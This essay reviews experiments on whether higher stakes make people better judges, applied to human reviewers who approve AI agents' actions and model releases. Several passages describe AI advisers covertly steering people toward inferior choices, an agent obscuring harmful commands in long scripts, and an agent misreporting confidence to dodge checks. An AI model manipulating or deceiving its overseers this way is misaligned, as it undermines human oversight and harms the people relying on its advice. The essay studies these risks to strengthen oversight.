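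Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why people choke when stakes are high. Thoughts about the reward may take up attention that the task needs, which would be a problem for a release reviewer who has to keep several steps of a long safety argument in mind. People may also start to monitor a skill that normally runs by itself, like a golfer who thinks about each part of the swing. An experienced engineer who usually recognises a dangerous command at a glance might begin to second-guess that reaction. A third explanation is that performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal and declines beyond it. Choking doesn't seem to require uniquely human worries, since in *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* (2021), three monkeys became less successful at a reaching task when the reward rose from large to a "jackpot".

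Later experiments on people have often failed to find the effect in mental tasks. In *Does the size of rewards influence performance in cognitively demanding tasks?*, Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz (2020) gave 149 people in Denmark the same kind of number grids, as well as anagrams, and paid some of them five times as much per solution as others. In a preregistered analysis, they found no significant effect on performance or on how hard people said they had tried. The larger payment was only about €1.30 per problem, so this is weak evidence about very large sums.

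*The roles of selection and practice in mitigating negative responses* (Macera, 2025) came closer to the original stakes. Students at three Chilean universities worked on the number grids for a small prize and for one ten times as large, which could pay as much as half a month's tuition. The 144 students who had neither practised at length nor signed up knowing what the task was solved 6% fewer grids for the larger prize, a drop that could easily have been chance. Half of these students did worse for the larger prize and 40% did better. Two four-minute rounds will differ by luck even for someone who doesn't care about the money, so this split doesn't show that higher stakes hurt some people and help others.

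The Nairobi students didn't choke when offered a month's income either. Those offered this large bonus scored slightly lower on the two abstract puzzles, but neither difference was significant. Choking on mental tasks may well happen at extreme stakes, such as half a year's spending, but it isn't consistent enough for us to predict that a reviewer with a career at risk will judge worse.

### Reading a command and judging an argument

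Catching an unsafe request takes two steps. The reviewer has to look at the part that gives it away, and then recognise it as dangerous. Roughly speaking, the chance of a catch is the chance of looking multiplied by the chance of recognising. Here are some invented figures:

| Reviewer | Looks | Recognises | Catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, low stake | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Skilled, high stake | 80% | 90% | 72% |
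| Unskilled, low stake | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Unskilled, high stake | 80% | 20% | 16% |

The higher stake doubles how much each reviewer reads, but the skilled reviewer improves by 36 percentage points and the unskilled one by only eight. If the unskilled reviewer already read everything, raising the stake would bring no improvement.

Higher stakes are most likely to help when a judgment depends mainly on paying attention, as many approvals of single actions do. It is dull but not difficult to read a command to the end, open the file it will change and check that the folder is the one the agent named. In the permission-prompt study that Anthropic commissioned, the command was clearly dangerous to anyone who read it, so missing it was mostly a failure of attention.

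Some requests resemble the bat-and-ball problem, in that the wrong answer sounds right but the error is easy to see once the reviewer pauses. For example, an agent may say it is clearing out temporary files when the path leads to a customer's records. The Cognitive Reflection Test, which includes that problem, was the one task in Nairobi on which the large bonus clearly helped.

Finding a subtle flaw in a safety argument is more like the card puzzle. Suppose a developer claims that its test flags every model capable of helping with a cyberattack. To check this, a reviewer needs to see whether the test flagged the models already known to be capable, and whether any of the models that passed are capable. But the reviewer might naturally check whether the flagged models are capable, which is like turning over the green card, because a flagged model can't refute the claim. A reviewer who makes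 this mistake can spend another week on the flagged models and become more confident in the claim without learning any more about whether it is true.

The requester also affects how much skill it takes to judge a request. A reviewer can spot a one-line command to delete a folder just by reading it, but needs programming skill to find the same deletion in a 300-line script. An agent seeking approval for a harmful action could therefore make higher stakes less effective at improving accuracy by making its request more complicated.

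Clearer presentation improved the accuracy of students in Nairobi far more than money did. With the small bonus, 19% solved the abstract card puzzle and 59% solved the version set in a bar, a difference of 40 percentage points. Multiplying the bonus by a hundred added at most 14 points to either version. The bar puzzle may have been easier because people are good at spotting cheats, so a plainer permission prompt won't necessarily help as much.

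### Students and professionals

The obvious objection is that we can learn little about security engineers or senior executives from students solving puzzles. This is a serious objection on the labour and capital account, because professionals have the capital that students lack and so should gain more from extra effort.

Macera provides some evidence that even a little training can make people respond better to a high stake. In the experiment, 65 randomly chosen students could practise the number grids for up to 20 minutes before working for money. With the small prize, they did hardly better than the students without this practice (6.26 grids against 6.18). With the large prize, their score rose by 9%, while the other students' score dipped. A further 84 students, who had answered an advertisement for people who were fast at adding up, improved by 12%, but they were not chosen at random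 and may have differed in other ways.

General ability seems to matter less than practice at the task. The Nairobi students did about as well on the unpaid Cognitive Reflection questions as participants in 118 mostly American and European studies, and Enke and colleagues found no reliable sign that students with better grades or higher intelligence test scores gained more from the large bonus. A clever reviewer without the relevant training may likewise gain no more from higher stakes than a less able one.

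Expertise also transfers poorly. Camerer and Hogarth describe bidders who gradually learned to avoid overpaying in auctions with three participants. When the number rose to six, they should have bid more cautiously, but they raised their bids. They had learned what worked with three people without learning why. Similarly, a security engineer who is excellent at judging shell commands may struggle with a risk report that depends on whether a test drew out a model's full abilities. Overseers approving new kinds of AI system will keep facing problems that nobody has practised.

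Professionals also make systematic errors when the stakes are high. Enke and colleagues cite field studies of such errors among asylum judges, loan officers and art buyers, though these studies don't compare the same people at low and high stakes. Holst-Hansen and Bergenholtz review research finding that professional golfers putt worse when more money depends on the shot, so extensive training doesn't prevent choking under pressure, at least in sport.

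Laboratory experiments probably understate how much stakes improve judgment, because they last only an hour or two, and in that time people can work harder but can't become much more skilled. Camerer and Hogarth point out that outside the laboratory, people whose incentives change can take classes, ask for advice and practise. A reviewer who will have to answer for a release decision next year has time to learn how dangerous-capability tests fail, or to find a colleague who already knows.

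## Persuasion and group pressure when the outcome matters to the listener

The students who solved puzzles in Nairobi and Chile had nobody trying to talk them into a wrong answer, but reviewers often do. A reviewer who spends more time on a request may spend most of that time reading what the requester wrote. Whether the extra time helps depends on how people respond to arguments about things that affect them personally.

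### Thinking about the argument

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, is still a standard account of persuasion. Elaboration means thinking about the merits of a message, for example by comparing a claim with what one already knows or looking for a gap in the reasoning. People who elaborate a lot take the "central route" and change their minds if the arguments seem good. People who elaborate little take the "peripheral route" and rely on cues that need little thought, such as whether the speaker is an expert or how many people agree. How much someone elaborates depends on both motivation and ability. A personal stake adds motivation, but a reviewer who can't follow a safety argument will still have to rely on cues.

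Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) tested this in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. University students listened to a recording that argued that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. Some students heard that the exam might start the following year, so they would have to take it, while others heard that it might start in ten years, after they had left. The recording gave either strong arguments, based on data, or weak ones, based on anecdotes and personal opinion. The experimenters attributed it either to a national commission on higher education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or to a class at a local high school.

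Students with nothing at stake went mainly by the source, and agreed more with the commission than with the high-school class. Those who might have to take the exam paid much more attention to the quality of the arguments, and the source made little difference. The experimenters assigned the stake at random, so this is good evidence that a stake can change how people respond to persuasion. A threat to graduation is also more like a threat to a reviewer's career than a bonus of a few pounds is.

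A reviewer with a lot to lose should therefore be less impressed by an agent's reputation, or by a request that merely looks thorough. But the same process makes good arguments more persuasive. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Issue Involvement Can Increase or Decrease Persuasion by Enhancing Message-Relevant Cognitive Responses* (1979), Petty and Cacioppo found that personal relevance made students agree less with weak arguments and more with strong ones.

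Researchers in this tradition usually sort arguments by testing them on a separate group of people, and call an argument strong if it mostly prompts favourable thoughts in people who consider it carefully. A false argument can easily count as strong if it is coherent and nothing the listener knows contradicts it.

Whether higher stakes reduce unsafe approvals can depend on how often the agent's arguments are strong, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a reviewer with little at stake approves half of all unsafe requests, whatever the agent writes. A reviewer with more at stake reads the arguments closely, and approves 20% of unsafe requests with weak arguments and 80% of those with strong ones. If a quarter of the arguments for unsafe requests are strong, the higher stake reduces unsafe approvals from 50% to 35%. If three quarters are strong, it increases them to 65%. In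 this example, the higher stake is harmful when more than half of the arguments are strong, and a capable model can probably write arguments that persuade a careful reader most of the time.

However, the students had only the recording to judge from. A reviewer can also open the file, run the command in a test environment or ask a colleague for the raw results. If the more careful reviewer did this for half of the requests and always recognised the problem, the 65% would fall to about 33%. So the effect of higher stakes depends heavily on whether the reviewer spends the extra effort on the argument or on evidence that the requester didn't supply.

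### Caring about an outcome, a value or an impression

*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) pooled the existing experiments and sorted them into three groups by why listeners felt involved in the issue. In some, the issue touched on their values. In others, such as the exam study, it affected an outcome they wanted. In the rest, they cared about the impression their opinion would make on other people.

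The effect on persuasion depended on the kind of involvement. People whose values were at issue were harder to persuade than uninvolved people. People with an outcome at stake were easier to persuade with strong arguments and somewhat harder to persuade with weak ones, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts. People concerned about the impression they made were slightly harder to persuade.

A bonus or a fine gives a reviewer an outcome to care about. A threat to their reputation does too, but it also makes them care about the impression they make. That second kind of involvement has only a small effect, so money and reputation may work differently. A security engineer who sees catching dangerous commands as part of who they are is involved through their values. They might resist bad arguments better than a reviewer with a large bonus, but they might also resist good ones and so block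 more safe requests.

Petty and Cacioppo disputed this scheme in *Involvement and Persuasion* (1990). They argued that the studies of values mostly compared people who already cared about an issue with people who didn't, and that the two groups may also have differed in knowledge and in how extreme their opinions were. They held that every kind of involvement makes people think more, and that people with firm opinions use the extra thinking to defend them. Johnson and Eagly replied in the same journal and kept the distinction. If Petty and Cacioppo are right, the engineer resists because of what the engineer already knows and believes, and an employer can't produce the same resistance by getting an inexperienced reviewer to care more.

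It is also uncertain how dependable the central result is. Johnson and Eagly found that the pattern for outcomes came mainly from researchers associated with Ohio State University, where Petty and Cacioppo had trained, and was weaker in other researchers' work. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), a large replication project, tested a related prediction, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Good arguments persuaded people more than bad ones, but the difference was no larger among those who enjoyed thinking. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) later found the predicted pattern using a procedure they considered more faithful to the theory. These later studies measured a personality trait instead of giving anyone a stake, so they bear only indirectly on the exam experiment. I would still rely on the model to predict the direction of the effect, but not its size.

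### Disagreeing with a unanimous group

A reviewer may also have to disagree with colleagues, since a release decision usually involves several people, some of whom have already made up their minds. Psychologists study this kind of pressure by placing a participant among confederates, who pretend to be participants but give answers the experimenter has chosen.

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996) varied the stakes in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*. Participants saw a picture of a culprit and then tried to pick him out of a line-up. On critical trials, they first heard two confederates agree on the wrong man. In the easy version they had plenty of time to look at the pictures, and in the hard version the pictures appeared only briefly. Some participants believed they were helping with a pilot study. Others heard that the police and courts might use the test, and that the most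 accurate participants would win $20. The figures are the percentages of critical trials on which participants gave the confederates' wrong answer.

| Task | Low importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33% | 16% |
| Hard | 35% | 51% |

Raising the importance of the task roughly halved conformity when people could see the right answer for themselves, but increased it when they couldn't. This makes sense if people use others' answers as evidence. Someone who got a poor look at the culprit and badly wants to be right has a good reason to trust two people who seem to have seen him clearly. That person misjudges how reliable the other two are, and wanting to be right doesn't correct the mistake.

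Higher stakes could therefore make a reviewer harder to persuade on one approval and easier to persuade on another. If a command plainly deletes a customer database, a reviewer with more to lose should find it easier to overrule a colleague who wants to run it. If the question is whether a test drew out all of a model's dangerous abilities, the same reviewer may rely more on four colleagues who say it did. Their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears, particularly if all four have read the same summary. Baron and colleagues raised the cash prize and the task's apparent importance to others together, so we can't tell which made the difference.

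Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, raised the stakes with money alone. In Switzerland, they repeated Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which people say which of three lines is the same length as a fourth. People working alone hardly ever get this wrong. When five confederates gave the same wrong answer aloud, participants who earned nothing for correct answers got 33% of those trials wrong, about as many as in Asch's day. Participants randomly assigned to earn money for correct answers got 25% wrong.

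Paying people reduced conformity on an easy task, as in the line-up experiment, but removed only about a quarter of the errors. Most of these people could presumably see which line was right, but some found speaking up in front of five strangers so unpleasant that they gave up money to avoid it. A reviewer who has to block a launch in front of colleagues who have worked on it for months faces much stronger social pressure, and a stake in being right has to outweigh that pressure.

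### Judges who badly want to catch a liar

An agent that hides a harmful purpose is lying, so we might also ask whether people detect lies better when they have more reason to. Their accuracy is low to begin with. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined the results of about 200 studies and found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

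In Forrest and Feldman's *Detecting Deception and Judge's Involvement: Lower Task Involvement Leads to Better Lie Detection* (2000), students watched recordings of people lying or telling the truth, and those who felt less involved in the task judged them more accurately. Forrest and Feldman had predicted this from the elaboration likelihood model, expecting involved judges to concentrate on what a speaker says, which a liar can prepare, and less involved judges to go by manner and expression, which are harder to control.

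In *Genius Is 1% Inspiration and 99% Perspiration… Or Is It?* Porter and colleagues (2007) also found that more motivated judges were less accurate at telling true stories from false ones. Porter and ten Brinke later suggested that strong motivation produces tunnel vision. In their account, people form an impression of someone's honesty almost at once, and those who care about the decision then interpret ambiguous evidence to fit it.

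In both studies, more motivated judges did worse, but I wouldn't put much weight on this for AI oversight. The judges were students watching strangers on video, and their accuracy was so close to chance that modest differences are hard to estimate. If Forrest and Feldman are right, involved judges did worse because they neglected better cues in facial expressions and tone of voice, which an agent's written request doesn't have. The judges also couldn't check anything, whereas a reviewer can look at the files that a command would change.

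Tunnel vision is the more worrying explanation because it could apply to text. A release reviewer who found a developer trustworthy in the first meeting might interpret the next 200 pages of evidence as confirmation, and read them more thoroughly because their career depends on the decision.

### Chatbots arguing with people who are paid to be right

Recent experiments use AI models as the persuaders. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took it alone, and others chatted about each question with a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

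| Quiz takers | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With a human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. The questions were not obscure; one asked whether Hemingway wrote *The Old Man and the Sea*. Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it argued for the truth, and lowered it more when it argued for a falsehood. Averaged over both cases, people who talked to Claude scored about the same as people who worked alone.

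Every quiz taker had the same incentive, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would have made them more resistant. It does show that paying people to be right isn't enough to protect them, at least at the pay offered for an online quiz. The rules also prohibited web searches, so quiz takers could only compare the argument with what they already knew, however much they cared about the money. The students in the exam study were in much the same position. A reviewer who can look things up should do better.

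Claude may have succeeded partly because it sounded certain. It used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely" than humans did, and this difference statistically accounted for about a fifth of its advantage. This analysis was exploratory, and such words may just go along with other features of the model's writing. Still, a listener with a stake is supposed to ignore cues like certainty and focus on the arguments.

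Claude's advantage was about 13 percentage points on the first question, but it shrank by about one point with each further question, mainly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same experience with a human partner made no clear difference. This is encouraging for action reviewers, who may deal with the same agent for months. However, the quiz takers' partner argued for a falsehood half of the time, so they had far more chances to notice than a reviewer would if only 2% of an agent's requests were unsafe.

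In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) of the University of Bayreuth gave people a financial decision with a provably right answer. They first decided how much of an income of 100 units to put into an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, the other 6 units per purchase and 3% at the end. However the index performs, the first is better for anyone investing up to 66 units per period and the second for anyone investing more.

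Of the investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. The others chatted with either a human adviser or a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each adviser promoted one of the funds, chosen at random, and human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose it.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
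|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay person | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, representing the bank, would get a bonus depending on which fund they chose, but they didn't know which choice would trigger it. This warning made no measurable difference. Warning reviewers that an agent may have its own interests, without telling them what those interests are, might not help much either.

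A chatbot could mislead even people who usually chose correctly on their own. Investors for whom the second fund was better chose correctly 87.7% of the time without advice, but only about 48% of the time when a chatbot promoted the worse fund. They may have relied on a shortcut, such as picking the lower percentage fee, that happened to give the right answer in their case but left them unable to counter the chatbot's arguments.

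Investors could easily check the advice by converting each fund's purchase fee into a percentage and adding it to the final fee. For someone investing 100 units, the first fund costs 2% plus 9%, or 11%, and the second costs 6% plus 3%, or 9%. But investors had very little reason to do this. Their pay depended on which fund they chose, but with these fees and the experiment's exchange rate, choosing the worse fund cost them at most about 9 pence on average. The human advisers had nearly thirty times as much to gain from persuading an investor as the investor had to lose. Under the effort model, even a minute of arithmetic isn't worth doing to save a few pence, so the experiment doesn't show that people would give in as easily when their savings are at risk.

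Greubel and colleagues didn't assign stakes of different sizes, so their data can't isolate the effect of stakes. Investors did choose better when the amount they had invested was further from the point at which the two funds are equally good. Further from that point, the gap between the funds is larger, so a mistake costs more. But a larger gap is also easier to see, and the investors had picked the amounts themselves.

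In another experiment, the listeners had nothing to lose. Sahand Sabour and colleagues published it in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated four options for hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Some advisers had a secret scoring rule that gave them 100 points if the person ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best.

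Advisers with this hidden aim multiplied people's odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift was up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Giving the adviser a set of established manipulation tactics did not reliably increase the effect. Most people still found the advisers helpful, including 87% and 79% of those who discussed financial decisions with the two kinds of misaligned adviser. Some noticed without prompting that the adviser might have an ulterior motive.

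Nobody had to wear the fitness tracker, so these results show how an adviser can shift the opinions of people who have no reason to check the advice. We can't estimate the effect of stakes by comparing this experiment with the Bayreuth one, because the two differ in their questions, models, conversation length and much else. An experimenter could measure that effect fairly cheaply by repeating the Bayreuth experiment with losses multiplied by 100 for half of the investors.

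### An honest agent that argues for one side

In all of these experiments, some advisers promoted an answer that was worse for the listener. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a subtler test on professionals. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action causes, to analyse data with an AI coding agent. The participants had to determine whether an advisory service for farms was effective, then recommend that a fictional farming cooperative either extend it to every farm or end it.

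The analysts had to make four choices with no single right answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes two of them: whether to measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and whether to give more weight to farms that produce more. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's German report on the trial, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent was told to stay honest, not to falsify any data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know that the agent had been assigned a side.

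The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The agent stated its preference first on 77% of the choices, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so analysts often had no opinion of their own to defend. But even analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Disagreement from the agent made a switch 53 percentage points more likely than agreement did.

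The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its randomly chosen side on that decision shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But its randomly chosen sides on the earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Someone who steers the small decisions that an analysis depends on may not need to argue about the conclusion.

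Professional knowledge doesn't seem to have helped much. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agent's influence did not reliably vary with research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI. But with only 50 analysts, the trial could have detected only a large difference. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of analysis experience. Specialists working in their own field might have held more opinions before interacting with the agent.

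The experimenters randomised the agent's preferences but not the analysts' stakes, so we can't learn from the trial how the analysts would have responded to a bonus or a threat to their reputations. The cooperative was fictional, so a poor recommendation couldn't have hurt any farmers. I also doubt that a simple bonus for accuracy would have changed much, because both options were defensible on each of the four choices, which left no correct answer to reward. Even with a bonus, an analyst who trusts the agent's judgment more than their own has no reason to work alone, as in the effort model.

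A stake in the outcome could matter more if it gave analysts a reason to argue the other side. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. Even if these analysts had expected a manager to question them, many could have defended their choices fluently with the agent's arguments.

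Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since either option was acceptable and the agent argued honestly. Its help was also valuable. IT之家 reports serious flaws in the methods or code of 55% of the analyses people did without AI and 6% of those they did with it. But the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and a developer's safety case may have the same weakness. Someone has to decide which tests count, how to treat an ambiguous result and which earlier model makes a fair comparison. If an AI has argued for one option in each of those choices, a release reviewer with a career at stake could search the analysis for errors, find few, and approve the release with more confidence than before.

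## Following wrong AI advice when accuracy is paid

Experimenters can pay people for accuracy when questions have known answers, which the choices in Anthropic's trial did not. Several teams have done this while giving people advice from an AI that was sometimes or always wrong. Most of these experiments test whether people accept a wrong answer, which is easier to resist than a long argument for one. They are still the closest evidence available on how stakes affect a reviewer whose AI is wrong.

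### An AI that was nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say "I don't know". Some people could get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time.

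Following an AI that is usually right makes sense, so an experimenter who sees people rely on one can't tell whether they are being careless or saving effort without losing much. The researchers therefore picked questions about details that online text rarely mentions. A model trained mostly on such text tends to make up the answers, so people who deferred to this AI gained almost nothing.

In the first experiment, where nobody had money at stake, people without the AI said "I don't know" to 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

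In the other three experiments, randomly chosen participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know". Study 3 had 843 participants, and those with money at stake saw a reminder of the payment rule with every question.

| Group in Study 3 | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
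| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, nothing at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

The stake made people more careful. Those who could ask the AI did so for an average of 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.27 when it wasn't, and they gave more right answers. But they still gave more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the same stake and no AI. Under the payment rule, they would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, while people without the AI would have lost about 3 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by answering "I don't know" every time.

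Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that having the AI would weaken the stake's effect on how often people said "I don't know", but they found no measurable weakening. The stake raised that rate by nine percentage points without the AI and by six with it. Having the AI lowered the rate by much more than the stake raised it.

In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, much as an agent's explanation appears in a permission prompt. The stake raised accuracy from 7% to 14% and "I don't know" responses from 1% to 7%. Participants saw the advice whether or not they wanted it, so the stake must have made some of them reject it.

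### Acting sensibly on a false belief

When a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering makes money on average whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Study 2 used the same payments and asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Among people with money at stake, those with the AI gave an average rating of 73.5, although only 17% of their answers were right. Those without the AI averaged 37.7 and got 33% right.

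Someone who thinks an answer is 74% likely to be right should give it. Most people with the AI were therefore acting sensibly on a false belief when they answered, like the reviewer in the effort model who overestimates the AI's reliability. People without the AI also answered more often than the payment rule justified, so false confidence explains much of the behavior but not all of it.

As with the threshold for blocking a request, only the ratio between the two payments matters, so multiplying both by a hundred wouldn't change how sure people should be before answering. If a wrong answer cost 90 cents and a right one still earned 10, people should answer only when they are more than 90% sure, and "I don't know" should become much more common. A reviewer would likewise hold more requests, including safe ones, until somebody else had looked at them.

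A larger stake could also help by making it worthwhile to check the AI's advice. Someone might have to track down a clip of an Italian comedy to find out which car a character drives, and few people would do that to turn a 10-cent loss into a 10-cent gain. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked anything up. They also note that nobody knows whether larger stakes, or stakes involving reputation, would make people behave more as they do without an AI.

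This AI was also wrong far more often than a real agent is likely to be, so participants who noticed one mistake had more reason to distrust its other answers than a reviewer usually would. The same stake might therefore reduce how often a reviewer follows wrong advice by even less.

### Pay and immediate feedback together

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people became better at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They gave people puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, along with a chatbot that they had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. People could choose whether to open the chat.

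In the third experiment, 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out immediately after each question whether they had got it right. Another 212 people got neither the money nor the feedback. Everyone had to answer one of the questions, at a random point, without the chatbot.

| Measure | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
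| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Answered correctly without the AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only questions on which people opened the chat. People with pay and feedback rejected more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so they weren't just more suspicious of the AI. If we treat rejecting the AI's answer as blocking a request, their sensitivity, *d′*, was about 1.2, versus about 0.3 for the other group. This is encouraging, although pay and feedback may also have changed which questions people opened the chat for.

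But even with pay and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers they asked for. The last row of the table is also a reason for caution, because pay and feedback raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points when people had no AI and by about 15 points when the AI was wrong. So people may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they were solving the puzzles better, rather than because they had become especially wary of the AI. Compared with having no AI, a wrong AI lowered accuracy by about 12 points in the group without pay or feedback and by about 19 points in the group with them. These differences are rough because each person answered only one question without the AI.

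Even with pay and feedback, frequent users (those who used the chatbot at least twice) depended heavily on its accuracy. They answered 84.8% of the questions correctly when the AI was right and 40.6% when it was wrong. This 44-point gap was only a little smaller than the 50-point gap among frequent users without pay or feedback.

Shaw and Nave always gave the pay and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. Two other studies suggest that the feedback may have mattered a lot. When Enke and colleagues replaced a small bonus with one worth a month's income, scores on a version of the same test rose by only about ten points. Jones and colleagues found that feedback made people much less willing to trust a consistently wrong assistant. These studies used different participants and questions, though, so the comparisons aren't conclusive. An experiment with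 four groups, given pay, feedback, both or neither, could separate the effects.

In oversight, an employer can introduce a bonus much more easily than immediate feedback, which reviewers rarely get after an unsafe approval. A bonus without feedback might produce results more like those of Marcoccia and colleagues.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether the AI was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, average confidence was 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it wasn't. Confidence was about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. An employer who asks reviewers to double-check only when they feel unsure would therefore miss many of the approvals in which the AI had misled them.

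### Paying people to think for themselves

The bonus experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* varied what participants were paid for but kept their maximum earnings the same. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and confidence level. They could then accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves on a screen that no longer showed the AI's answer.

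One group earned 6 pence for every right answer. A second group earned 3 pence for a right answer and a flat bonus of 3 pence if they chose to classify the photograph themselves. A third group also earned 3 pence for a right answer, but their bonus was 6 pence and applied only when the AI's confidence was low. This targeted bonus was meant to direct people's effort to the cases where it was most useful.

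| Measure | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right where people tend to beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to work alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses changed how people worked far more than they changed the results. With the targeted bonus, people accepted the AI's answer less than half as often, but their overall accuracy rose by only one percentage point. Most of the drop in acceptance came on photographs where following the AI did little harm. On photographs where people tend to be more accurate than the AI, they accepted only 22.1% of its answers without a bonus and 13.1% with the targeted bonus. A manager who measured only how often reviewers overruled the AI would greatly overestimate how much the bonus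 improved accuracy.

The rise in accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% is more promising, because it occurred on the photographs where human judgment adds the most. The paper reports the rise as highly significant, but it is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and a standard comparison of two groups of 60 people would often fail to distinguish an effect that small from chance. The change in reliance is large enough to avoid this problem, but a larger experiment is needed to confirm the gain in accuracy.

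The flat bonus gave people a reason to pretend they had classified a photograph themselves. They could click the button to classify it, enter the AI's answer from memory, and collect the extra 3 pence. One participant described agreeing with the AI and deciding to "go ahead and take the additional bonus payment". Some of the matching answers were probably honest, because the flat bonus led people to classify many photographs that the AI had already got right, and anyone who independently classified those correctly would give the same answer. The 45.4% in the table is therefore an upper limit on how often people gamed the flat bonus, and the true figure may be a good deal lower.

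Approval work offers similar opportunities. If a company paid reviewers extra for opening the file behind each request, some would open it, wait a few seconds and approve the request anyway, and the company's log would show a careful review.

The targeted bonus reduced copying, but it relied on the AI reporting its confidence honestly. An agent seeking approval for a harmful action could report high confidence, and the reviewer would then earn nothing extra for checking. Adapting the scheme for AI oversight would require a confidence estimate from a source the agent can't influence.

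### When pay makes people rely on AI more

Paying people for accuracy can make them rely more on advice. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2024), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, asked almost 1,500 people to estimate prices. Some received a fixed payment, some earned more for better estimates, and some competed in a tournament. Both groups with performance-based pay spent longer on the task and relied more on an algorithm's advice than the fixed-payment group did.

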